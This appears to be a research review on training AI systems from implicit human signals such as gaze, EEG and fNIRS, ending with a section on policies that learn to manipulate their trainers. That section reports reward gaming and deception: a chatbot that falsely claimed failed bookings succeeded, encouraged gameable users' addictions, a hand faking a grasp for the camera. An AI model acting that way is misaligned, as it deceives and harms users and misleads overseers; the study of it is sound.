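Eye movements show which words a reader dwells on, but not why. A long look at a word may mean interest, confusion or that the word is rare. Language model researchers have dealt with this by giving a reward model gaze data as an extra input, while still training it to score the answer people chose above the one they rejected. The model can then learn from those choices whether a long look is a good or bad sign.

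In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model both the text and predictions of how long a typical reader would look at each word. The predictions came from existing programs trained on recordings of people reading other texts, so they did not need to track the eyes of the people who compared answers.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, refined the method. Readers of English also take in letters next to the point they are looking at, about 3 to 4 to the left and 14 to 15 to the right. Lee and colleagues therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours. A neighbour at a distance of n words, or parts of words, gets a weight proportional to

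e^(−n² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the spread and can differ between left and right. The reward model learns both widths during training. In one version they averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right, which gives the next word on the left 46 per cent of the weight of the word itself, and the next word on the right 96 per cent.

The table shows how often a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, picked the answer that people or other raters had preferred. Random guessing would pick that answer 50 per cent of the time.

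| Test data | No gaze (Lopez-Cardona) | Best version with gaze (Lopez-Cardona) | Gaze on single words (Lee) | Gaze spread over neighbours (Lee) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST1 | 65.5% | 71.5% | 69.2% | 74.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 53.3% | 62.4% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| UltraFeedback | – | – | 65.7% | 74.2% |

The programs calculate the predicted gaze from the same text that the reward model already has, so the substantial gains can't come from anybody's reaction to the answers. The predicted gaze may still help by pointing the model to words that readers usually spend time on. The extra network layers that process the gaze data could also explain some of the improvement over the model without gaze.

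The resemblance to human reading doesn't seem to explain much of the further gain from spreading the gaze values. When Lee and colleagues used the same width on both sides, accuracy on OASST1 was 74.2 per cent, almost as high as with different widths. On HelpSteer2, the learned spread was wider on the left, the opposite of the pattern in people reading English. They suggest that spreading the values also smooths out errors in the predicted gaze, which would explain why results varied less between training runs.

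Both papers measured only how well the reward model predicts preferences, and neither used it to train a language model. According to Lee and colleagues, two other groups have used gaze in training. Kiegeland and colleagues used recorded human eye movements as direct feedback for a language model in 2024, and Galliamov and colleagues found in 2025 that gaze information made training more efficient without lowering performance. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues note that the 2024 project was limited to one task, controlling whether a text sounds positive or negative. They propose recording people's eye movements as they read answers from language models, which would show whether real gaze adds anything that a program can't predict from the text.

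## Training with brain signals

Heart rate and sweat show how aroused a person is, but not whether the person thinks the robot is doing well. Some brain responses are closer to a judgement because they occur after a person notices a mistake. Researchers measure these responses from outside the skull with EEG or functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). EEG picks up voltages on the scalp within milliseconds, while fNIRS shines light into the forehead and measures changes in blood oxygen, which take several seconds to develop.

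Brain signals could let people who can't speak or press a button train a robot. But in most of the studies from 2025 and 2026, the researchers replayed old brain recordings or had a program predict the brain response, so nobody was watching the robot while it learned.

### What evokes an error-related potential

Suppose a viewer wants a robot to fetch the blue cup, but the robot reaches for the red one. Within about half a second, the viewer's brain produces an ErrP, the error response described in the first section, without the viewer having to do anything. The ErrP changes the voltage on the scalp by only a few millionths of a volt.

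This steady timing makes credit assignment easier than with a button press or a smile. If the time when the mistake became visible is available, the software can search the matching part of the recording for the ErrP. This works for a sudden wrong turn. When an arm drifts slowly towards the red cup, there is no single moment to search from, because one viewer may notice the mistake after 10 centimetres and another after 20.

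Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed in 2002 that the brain's response to a person's own errors reflects an outcome worse than predicted. If this also holds for a robot's mistakes, the error-related potential (ErrP) depends on what the viewer expects as well as on what the robot does. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* that brain responses to rare and unexpected events are typically larger than those to common ones.

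A beginner robot that is wrong three times out of four may therefore evoke weaker ErrPs than a skilled robot that makes the same mistake once an hour. This would be another form of policy-dependent feedback, and a decoder trained on rare errors could then work worst at the start of training, when the robot needs the most help.

### How software turns EEG into a reward

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, describe a typical decoder. They used public recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot, which sometimes made mistakes. The processing had four steps:

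1. Take the signals from 32 electrodes, recorded 1,000 times a second, and reduce them to 256 readings a second.
2. Filter out everything slower than 1 cycle or faster than 20 cycles a second, because the ErrP is a fairly slow wave.
3. Cut out a two-second window lined up with the moment when the person saw what the robot did.
4. Pass the window to EEGNet, a small neural network, which estimates the probability that it contains an ErrP.

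Each window contains 32 × 512 = 16,384 numbers, and the ErrP changes only a few of them, and only slightly. Blinks and tense muscles produce much larger voltages than the ErrP does. Researchers can make the ErrP visible by averaging many windows, but a robot that learns from every action needs each window classified separately, which is called single-trial classification.

For most of the 12 people, the decoder classified between 70 and 90 per cent of windows correctly. If its errors are random, a learner needs about 1.6 times as many reactions at 90 per cent accuracy as with a perfect decoder, and about 6 times as many at 70 per cent, by the formula in the section on measurement error.

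Accuracy can also be misleading if the test contains few errors. A decoder that never reports an error is 80 per cent accurate when the robot is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Many EEG researchers therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors the decoder detects and the share of correct actions it recognises as correct. The decoder that never reports an error scores 50 per cent on this measure, the same as guessing. Even when a decoder has high balanced accuracy, most of the errors it reports are false alarms if the robot's mistakes are rare enough.

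The length of the window limits how fast the robot can act. If it takes five actions a second, a two-second window covers ten of them, and the brain's responses to these actions overlap. ErrPs are therefore easiest to use when a robot moves in separate steps with a pause after each one.

### Early experiments with robots and games

In *Robot reinforcement learning using EEG-based reward signals* (2010), Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez used people's brain responses to a robot's performance as rewards. They could distinguish levels of error in single trials, and a learning algorithm could use the decoded responses to learn similar tasks. They also pointed out that such a reward could reflect what bothers a particular user, which a programmer might not know.

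Su Kyoung Kim, Elsa Kirchner and colleagues trained a real robot with live brain signals in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017). The robot had to learn which action to take for each of a person's gestures. After each action, a decoder checked the person's EEG for an error-related potential (ErrP). Seven people took part with a simulated robot and seven with the real one. The decoder's balanced accuracy was 91 per cent in the simulation and 90 per cent with the real robot, and the robot learned the right actions.

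The task suited ErrPs well because the robot had only a few actions, and each was clearly right or wrong for the gesture just before it. The robot didn't have to plan ahead or work out which earlier movement had caused a problem. People knew what they had meant by each gesture, so they could recognise a wrong response immediately. The result shows that live training with ErrPs can work, but training a robot to move smoothly through a crowded room is much harder.

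Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, used three simple navigation games and found that a decoder trained on one could detect error-related potentials (ErrPs) in another without new training data. This greatly reduces preparation, since people otherwise have to watch many deliberate mistakes before they can train an agent. The decoder may still fail for a new person, however. In tests with real users, the feedback also sped up the agent's learning.

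### A robot arm and replayed recordings

A 2025 study by Suzie Kim (not the Kim of the gesture study) used a harder task, in which a simulated arm had to pick up a can and carry it past several other objects to a goal. Kim and colleagues converted the probability p of an ErrP into a reward of 1 − p, multiplied it by a weight, and added the result to the environment reward.

The researchers compared this arm with two others that had no brain feedback. One received a sparse reward, which covered only success and collisions. The other also received a dense reward, which a programmer had written to keep the arm close to an ideal path. The table shows the share of successful attempts in each third of training.

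| Reward | First third | Second third | Last third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Sparse plus decoded EEG | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Dense | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

The arm with EEG feedback did much better than the one with the sparse reward, which hardly ever succeeded. It also stayed closer to the ideal path, although its path was no more efficient in the last third.

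However, Kim and colleagues trained this arm by playing back EEG from the 12 people who had watched a different robot years earlier. Nobody watched the arm itself. They say they aligned the EEG windows in time with the arm's actions, but they don't say how they decided which recording belonged to which action.

What the result means depends on how the program chose which EEG recording to play. It could have done this in at least two ways, neither of which involves a person judging the arm. When the arm swung towards the bottle, for example, the program could recognise the mistake and play a recording of somebody who had just seen an error. The arm would then learn from the program's rule, and the EEG would only add noise. Alternatively, the program could play the recordings in their original order. The brain signals would then be unrelated to the arm's actions, and any improvement would need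 another explanation, such as a change in how the arm explores.

The researchers could help separate these explanations by giving the arm the same decoded values in random order. If it learned just as quickly, the match between brain response and action couldn't be the reason. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) draws the same distinction for robots that combine EEG with other sensors, separating the question of whether the EEG improves a decision from whether the improvement depends on correctly matched brain data.

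The same work recommends checking the gain from EEG for each decision as well as on average. It defines this gain as the reduction in prediction loss when the robot uses the EEG. Suppose a robot gives the correct answer a probability of 70 per cent without EEG. If EEG raises this to 80 per cent, the gain on the usual logarithmic scale is ln(0.8 / 0.7), or about 0.13. If EEG lowers it to 40 per cent, the gain is about −0.56, which cancels out about four of the improvements. A robot may therefore do best to ignore the EEG in some situations, even if it helps overall.

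### How much to trust the success rates

In November 2025, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, reported a similar experiment with the same recordings and another simulated arm. This time the brain reward was

r = r_env + α(0.5 − p)

where r_env is the sparse reward and α is the weight of the feedback. An uncertain decoder with p = 0.5 now adds nothing. If p is 0.8 and α is 0.3, the arm loses 0.09. With the earlier formula, the arm gained something at every step unless the decoder was completely sure of an error. In a task that ends on success, this could have encouraged the arm to put off finishing, like the generously praised robots in the maze.

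The table shows the average results, with the standard deviation after each ± sign.

| Feedback weight α | Success rate | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No EEG | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a moderate weight works best and that too much brain feedback makes the arm overcautious. This is plausible, but the results vary too much to establish it. The reported standard deviation is 0.45, close to the 0.48 that results averaging 0.37 would have if every run were a complete success or a complete failure. The arm therefore usually either mastered the task or failed almost completely, so a few lucky runs could change the average a lot.

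The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind these averages. If each average came from five independent runs, the gap of 0.15 between 0.22 and 0.37 would have a much larger standard error, about 0.26. The gap would reach twice its standard error with about 60 runs per setting, and the drop from 0.22 to 0.14 at the highest weight would do so with about 150. Picking the best of five weights after seeing the results also makes the gain look larger than it is.

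A second test gives somewhat better support. Kim and colleagues ran the experiment at α = 0.3 five times with each of the 12 people's decoders, and nearly all the decoders led to faster learning than the sparse reward. But the sparse reward doesn't depend on a person, so the 12 comparisons may all have used the same baseline runs. If learning in those runs was slow by chance, all 12 decoders would look better than they are.

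The results don't support the claim that moderate feedback reduces collisions. Collisions fell slightly at a weight of 0.3 but rose at 0.1 and 0.2. The standard deviations are large, so even the lower number at 0.5 could be due to chance.

The best weight also differed between the two papers. In the July experiment, the highest of the three weights, 0.7, performed best, while in November performance fell when the weight exceeded 0.3. The experiments used different formulas for the brain reward and different amounts of training, and the sparse reward alone was much more successful in November. A designer therefore can't assume that the best weight for one task will suit another.

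*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis approved in December, describes the July experiment again and gives the same success rates. It is not a replication, so the evidence for the arm comes from two experiments by one group using the same set of recordings.

### Reading blood oxygen

Researchers at Tufts University used fNIRS, which tolerates movement better than EEG and locates changes in the brain more precisely. But fNIRS is slow, because it detects the change in blood flow about 5 to 7 seconds after the brain activity. In that time, the bowling program from the Deep TAMER study would take 100 to 140 actions.

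*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 25 people wore a sensor on their foreheads. They watched or controlled characters in two video games, Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird, and a robot that moved a cube. When people only watched, a program was in control, and it began each attempt well but sometimes started to fail partway through. The robot then moved smoothly to the wrong place, or jerked about and dropped the cube.

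The researchers divided the recordings into windows of about 5 to 7 seconds, each starting 1 or 2 seconds after the last. They summarised each window in 48 numbers, such as the average and slope of each measurement, and labelled it by how well the program was doing at the end of the window. The blood response to that last moment had barely begun, so the label can't have matched the response to a single action. The method could still work because once a program began to fail, it kept failing until the attempt ended. The method therefore recognises stretches of good or bad behaviour rather than individual mistakes.

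The table shows how well a neural network distinguished good behaviour from bad. The F1 score combines the share of bad stretches the network detected with the share of its detections that were correct. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.50.

| Task | People in the training data | New people | New people, after calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching the robot | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
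| Controlling the robot | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Watching Lunar Lander | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Controlling Lunar Lander | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Watching Flappy Bird | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Controlling Flappy Bird | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

For new people, the decoder was no better than guessing on average. Calibrating it with a fifth of a new person's data raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.55, only slightly better than chance. A robot that relied on this decoder would need a long calibration session for every new user.

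Even the scores for people the decoder was trained on may be too high, because neighbouring windows share most of their readings. If one window is in the training data and the next is in the test data, the decoder is tested mostly on readings it was trained on. Santaniello and colleagues report that they used 60 per cent of the data for training, but not whether they kept neighbouring windows together. An earlier analysis by Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025), reported scores of about 77 per cent for the same kind of decision and up to 86 per cent with a simpler set of measurements. These differences suggest that the score depends heavily on how researchers process the data.

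Participants' attention was another problem. Some said the games were boring to watch, and a bored viewer may have no opinion for the decoder to detect, however good the sensor is.

### What helped the robot and what did not

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings from 21 people to train a new simulated robot without anyone watching it learn. They gave it the recorded movements of the earlier robot and the decoder's output for each one. After using up the recordings, the robot continued to practise on its own.

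They compared three ways to use the verdicts:

- changing the action values
- changing the priority of a recorded movement, which determines how often the robot learns from it
- changing the reward for the movement

Changing the action values clearly improved learning. Changing the priorities helped a little, and changing the reward made almost no difference. Santaniello and colleagues think the action values worked best because they influence the policy most directly. The baseline robot had the same recorded movements but no brain data, so the extra examples alone can't explain the gain. This design is stronger than that of the robot arm studies.

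The arm did seem to benefit when Suzie Kim's group added brain feedback to its reward, but the group's learning algorithms, signals and tasks were all different from those in the fNIRS study. The fNIRS result shows that the same signal can help or be useless depending on where it enters the algorithm, but it doesn't rule out brain signals as a reward.

The robot benefited most when it received the brain recordings at the start of training. They still helped a little if it could already complete the task 20 per cent of the time, but not once it did better than that. A decoder that is right about 70 per cent of the time can help a robot that is just starting to learn, but a more skilled robot probably gets better evidence from its own experience.

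To check that the brain signal caused the improvement, Santaniello and colleagues reversed some of the decoder's outputs at random. When the outputs changed the action values, reversing more of them shrank the advantage over the baseline. The reversals had no effect when the outputs changed only the reward, so the robot seems to have made little use of them in that case.

Some of the gain may have come from something other than correct verdicts. A noise level of 0.5 appears to mean that half the verdicts were reversed, which would make feedback with two possible verdicts no better than chance. At that level, the two-verdict version's performance fell only to about that of a three-verdict version, which still beat the baseline in most tests based on watching. Adding a typical value to the action values may help the robot even if the decoder is guessing.

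The other limitation is that the labels for training the decoder came from programs that could already do the task nearly perfectly, not from participants' opinions. For the finest-grained labels, the researchers compared each action with the actions that ten such programs would have taken. If a participant likes the robot to carry the cube slowly and well above the table, but the ten programs would move it fast and low, the participant's favourite movement is labelled as poor, and the decoder learns to interpret approval as disapproval.

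Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that they assume participants agree with a near-optimal policy. Their experiment therefore tests whether brain data can recover a judgement that a program could make without it, but not whether a robot can learn from brain data what a designer can't program.

### Driving with predicted brain responses

Zhuang and colleagues removed the person from training altogether. They recruited 32 people to drive in a virtual reality simulator while wearing 64 electrodes. Participants had to closely follow a car that braked hard at random intervals. The researchers analysed data from 20 participants, excluding 12 who felt motion sick or weren't engaged enough in the task.

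The braking evoked a P3, a rise in voltage 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising or important event. The P3 was larger when people had to brake themselves than when the simulator braked for them. Unlike an ErrP, a P3 shows that the event demanded the driver's attention, not that anyone made a mistake, so a driver who handles the situation perfectly can still produce a large one.

A neural network then learned to predict, from simplified images of the road, whether a driver would have a strong response. It was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The reward for a new driving program included a penalty equal to the predicted probability of a strong response. The program also lost 100 points for a collision and received a small penalty for standing still. Without that last penalty, it could have avoided alarming situations by parking, much like the car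 that learned to keep a predicted pulse steady.

Zhuang and colleagues trained each version five times and tested it in simulated towns that weren't used in its training. They scored driving from 0 to 100 based on distance covered, with a deduction for collisions. The comparison also included a program that imitated human drivers and one trained on 2,000 human choices between pairs of video clips. Making those choices took three people about ten hours.

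| Training method | Following a braking car | Turning left across traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Imitation of human drivers | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Choices between video clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The 63-point improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning is convincing for the braking car. It is almost four times its standard error, if the ± values describe the spread over the five runs. The advantage over the clip comparisons is only 13 points, with a standard error of about 22, so the study doesn't show that brain data work better than asking people. The gain in the left turn is also small compared with its uncertainty.

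Even the clear result has a simpler possible explanation. The network received only images of the road, so it may have learned only to detect when the car in front is close and braking. A hand-coded penalty based on that car's distance and speed might work as well. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test such a penalty in place of the predicted brain response, although McDuff and Kapoor had run this kind of check on their predicted pulse.

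Predicting the response greatly reduces the time and human effort needed for training, because a program can evaluate 204 images a second without breaks. But if the driving program produces a dangerous manoeuvre that no participant saw, the network can only extrapolate from people's responses to other situations. Zhuang and colleagues note that their network works only for the type of traffic situation on which they trained it.

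### Wrong goal or wrong method

An error-related potential (ErrP) indicates that something went wrong, but not what. If a person asks for water and the robot brings coffee, the robot has the wrong goal. If it walks to the kitchen tap when there is a bottle on the table, it has the right goal but the wrong method. A reward of −1 would not distinguish between these two errors.

Researchers at the Korean university KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia tried to tell these cases apart with a system called Neural Value Alignment. According to KAIST, Xin Xu was the first author of the paper, *Neural Value Alignment: Human–AI Collaboration Under Goal–Action Ambiguity*, which appeared online in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August 2026.

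The system looks for two kinds of prediction error in the EEG. A reward prediction error occurs when the result differs from what the person wanted, and a state prediction error occurs when a step on the way is unexpected. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *KAIST, 뇌파로 AI 오류 수정…신경 가치 정렬 기술 개발* that the team recorded people's EEG as they watched an AI system perform tasks, and found a different pattern for each kind of error and a third when both occurred together. A neural network learned to distinguish the patterns. If the network detects a reward prediction error, the AI system reconsiders the goal. If it detects only a state prediction error, the AI system keeps the goal and changes the method.

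Knowing whether the goal or the method was wrong could save a lot of trial and error. Suppose a robot can fetch three drinks in four ways each, which gives 12 combinations. After a failed attempt, a plain "wrong" rules out one combination and leaves 11. "Wrong goal" rules out all four ways of fetching that drink and leaves 8. "Right goal, wrong method" leaves only the three other ways of fetching that drink. But a decoding error also does more harm. If a wrong method is decoded as a wrong goal, the robot rules out the right drink.

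In simulations, the system adapted faster than existing methods when a person's goal suddenly changed or part of the signal was missing. The Korean news report doesn't give the decoder's accuracy or the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how reliable the distinction is. The Russian news article *Учёные научили ИИ получать обратную связь об ошибках напрямую из мозга человека* (2026) reports that the team has not yet tried the system on a freely moving robot, and that its use outside the laboratory is limited because it needs electrodes and EEG is sensitive to noise.

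A state prediction error could also be ambiguous, because people may be surprised by a good method they hadn't thought of as well as by a bad one. If the robot finds a second bottle closer to the person than the one on the table, the person's brain may register the unexpected step before the person realises it was better. A robot that always changed its method after such a signal would learn to do what people expect, even when it had found something they would like more.

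## When a policy learns to influence the people who reward it

If startling, flattering or misleading the trainer raises the reward, training will make a robot do these things more often, even if the robot doesn't understand the trainer. This differs from an accidental error in the reward, such as when the robot mistakes surprise for disapproval.

Suppose a robot hands cups to a trainer, who rewards better handovers by squeezing a force-sensing handle harder. Even if its handovers are poor, the policy can get a high reward by exploiting the sensor, making the handovers look good to the trainer, or changing the trainer's state or preferences.

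| How the signal rises | Example with the handle | Trainer's honest opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting the sensor or decoder | The robot holds the cup so far to one side that the trainer leans over and grips the handle for balance | "That was awkward" |
| Looking good to the trainer | The robot cracks the cup and turns the crack away from the trainer | "That was fine" |
| Changing the trainer | The robot drops a cup first, so the next ordinary handover comes as a relief | "That was excellent" |

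A better sensor would help only with the leaning trainer. With the cracked cup, the handle measures the trainer's opinion correctly, but the opinion is mistaken, so a second camera would help more. After the dropped cup, the trainer has seen everything and the handle has measured the approval correctly, but the trainer's standards have fallen.

A robot that hands cups to people can earn more reward by dropping some of them. Suppose a trainer who is used to clean handovers gives 0.2 for each one, but 0.8 for one that follows a dropped cup, and 0 for the drop itself. A robot that drops every other cup then averages 0.4 per cup, twice as much as one that never drops any. If the robot maximises its discounted return, it does better by dropping every other cup when its discount factor γ exceeds 1/3. A learner like TAMER, which considers only the present reaction, would compare 0 with 0.2 and hand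 over the cup.

### Rewarding machines for human happiness

The best-known dispute about this problem concerns bodily signals. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then use this learned recognition as the reward for much more intelligent machines. These machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat the predictions as reward.

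Hibbard preferred this to fixed laws of behaviour because he expected a very intelligent machine to find loopholes in any law. He also saw a loophole in his own idea, since rewarding average human happiness could reinforce killing unhappy people. For example, if three people have happiness levels of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, and it rises to 0.85 if the third person dies. He suggested a mother's love for her children as a better model, because she values each child and gives most attention to those who need it.

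Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, objected that a machine could satisfy this reward without making anyone's life better. Hibbard's message *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) quotes two of Yudkowsky's examples. The machine could give everybody a drug that causes euphoria, or it could fool the detector by building enormous numbers of tiny mannequins that register as happy people. Yudkowsky added that the design would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the power to replace humans. In a later book chapter, he asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces.

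Hibbard, in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), called it a contradiction that a machine could be intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but not intelligent enough to distinguish a smiley face from a human face. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a detector that recognised human expressions better than people do.

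Yudkowsky answered that the machine would know the difference, but that knowing it doesn't settle which cases count as good. A smiley face differs from an ordinary human smile, and so does the smile of somebody with severe burns. The detector's training has to determine that the burned person's smile counts and the smiley face doesn't. In the handle example, the robot may likewise have an excellent model of the trainer's posture, but if the reward is the force on the handle, it will use that model to make the trainer lean.

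Hibbard's reply works better against the mannequin example than the drug example. A better detector can reject a mannequin, but a drugged person really is smiling. Hibbard distinguished drug-induced pleasure from a fuller kind of well-being, but the detector would have to recognise that difference from a face or a voice.

Hibbard had revised the design by 2004 so that the detector keeps learning, and the people it currently recognises as human confirm or correct its judgements. This would help with mannequins that the first detector had wrongly accepted. But the machine also influences the people whose agreement trains the detector, and people on the euphoria drug might confirm that they are happy. Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky tested these ideas experimentally, and their dispute concerns machines far more powerful than any robot that has learned from faces.

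### When the observed reward is wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the problem in mathematical form. Every state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the learner sees only

R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s))

where Cₛ describes how the measurement goes wrong in that state. If the measurement is correct, Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged. In the position where the trainer leans on the handle, Cₛ might turn every true reward into 1. One of the paper's examples is a real program that learned a boat-racing game. It scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets again and again, and it lost every race.

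Everitt and colleagues first show that no learner can be guaranteed to do well if nothing is known about how measurements go wrong. For any set of true rewards R(s), there is another world where each true reward is 1 − R(s) and the errors are different, but the learner observes the same numbers. It therefore acts the same way in both worlds, and if it earns a true reward of 0.9 per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. They use this to show that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

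With the handle, the robot receives a reward of 1 when the trainer leans and 0.5 when the trainer sits upright. Leaning may inflate the reading, or the trainer may really prefer cups on that side and the upright reading may be too low. The rewards alone can't show which is true.

Real sensors are usually better understood than that, so Everitt and colleagues also studied an easier case, in which only a few states have wrong rewards, many states are truly good, and the learner can reach any state and stay there. Even then, a learner that maximises the observed reward can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, this is 0.99 out of a possible 1. Two corrupt states are enough to cause this regret, because the learner settles in the state that looks best, which may be one of the two.

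A learner that accounts for wrong rewards and tries to infer the true reward can do equally badly, because it has no evidence about which rewards are wrong. This worst-case result doesn't predict how often a robot will fail, but it shows that treating the signal as evidence, as Advise does with labels, is not a complete solution when the only evidence about a state comes from that state.

### When the trainer's preferences change

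Everitt and colleagues assume that a fixed true reward exists. This doesn't fit the dropped cup example, where the trainer judges the same handover by different standards at different times. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead let the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in state of mind θ would give for taking action a in state s and ending up in s′. An action can change θ as well as the outside world.

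In their main example, an AI system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so the system loses 100 points the first time. But the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives the system 100 points each time after that. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so the system gains by changing Bob if it interacts with him for at least three steps. Bob's ratings are honest at every step, but he would have objected to the whole plan before it began.

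A system that learns from people whose preferences can change has to prioritize some version of each person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose that version.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| The person at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
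| The person at the start | Can lock in views that the person would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people to change for the better, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| The person at each moment, provided that the system doesn't alter how their preferences develop | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Still rewards influence that pays off immediately |
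| One version that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing its goals can still change the person |
| Every possible version, each of whom must like the result at least as much as inaction | May allow only inaction |

Judging every handover by the trainer's first-day standards would stop the robot from dropping cups to lower those standards. But it would also stop the trainer from raising them to ask for smoother handovers, as trainers normally do.

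Carroll and colleagues list TAMER among the methods that use the person's judgement at each moment. An agent trained this way wouldn't drop a cup now to get more praise later, but it can still learn to influence people in ways that work immediately. Their example is clickbait, which gets attention at first but later disappoints the reader. Neither a short nor a long horizon is always safer, because a system that looks further ahead would account for that disappointment and stop using clickbait, but it would also learn kinds of influence that take longer to work.

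The examples are deliberately small, with numbers chosen to make each problem visible. The comparison suggests that no simple rule will work in every situation, but a tolerable compromise may still be possible for a particular robot and trainer.

### Chatbots that learned from simulated users

Appearing to succeed at a task is the easiest kind of gaming to demonstrate. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with people judging short video clips of its attempts. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. A better view was enough because the button the judges pressed worked properly and their preferences hadn't changed.

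In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for more harmful strategies in chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to avoid harmful answers. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The chatbot was trained on these examples, and the cycle repeated with new conversations.

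The four settings covered about 128,000 opening situations:

- In conversations about personal problems, the user wanted support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or violence.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this.
- In requests for advice, the user was considering something risky, such as trying a cigarette for the first time.
- In political conversations, the user's opinions showed in the question.

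Harmful behaviour developed within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged users' addictions, in one case with advice on stealing medicine from a pharmacy. In the booking conversations, it claimed failed bookings had succeeded, carried on as if it hadn't tried to book, or suggested the trip was a bad idea. Another model, Gemma 2, also became more harmful in versions with up to 27 billion parameters.

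In these first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic because many people with personal problems would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful habits, while behaving normally with everyone else.

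Such a small group can matter because the chatbot can treat users differently. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 4. If 2 per cent of users are gameable and the chatbot can't tell them apart from the rest, giving everyone the harmful reply changes the average rating by 0.02 × 4 − 0.98 × 4 = −3.84 points. If it can identify them, it can give the harmful reply only to them, gaining 4 points with each and losing nothing with the others. The average over all users would then rise by only 0.08 points, so it would hardly show the change.

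Further tests made half of the users gameable and varied the clues to which ones they were. In one, the background information differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to harm the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the background described gameable users as gullible, perhaps because that description made it more careful at first. In another test, the opening situations were identical, so the chatbot had to use the conversation to tell which users were gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users.

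A robot's policy could similarly learn which trainers squeeze the handle out of politeness or nerves. But Williams and colleagues used language models as their users, and wrote the instructions that made them reward harmful replies. The results show that a model can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit such users, but they don't measure how common such users are. As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, also from 2024, which found that training on human feedback can lead a language model to mislead its evaluators about facts and computer code.

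### Goodbyes, hearts and thumbs

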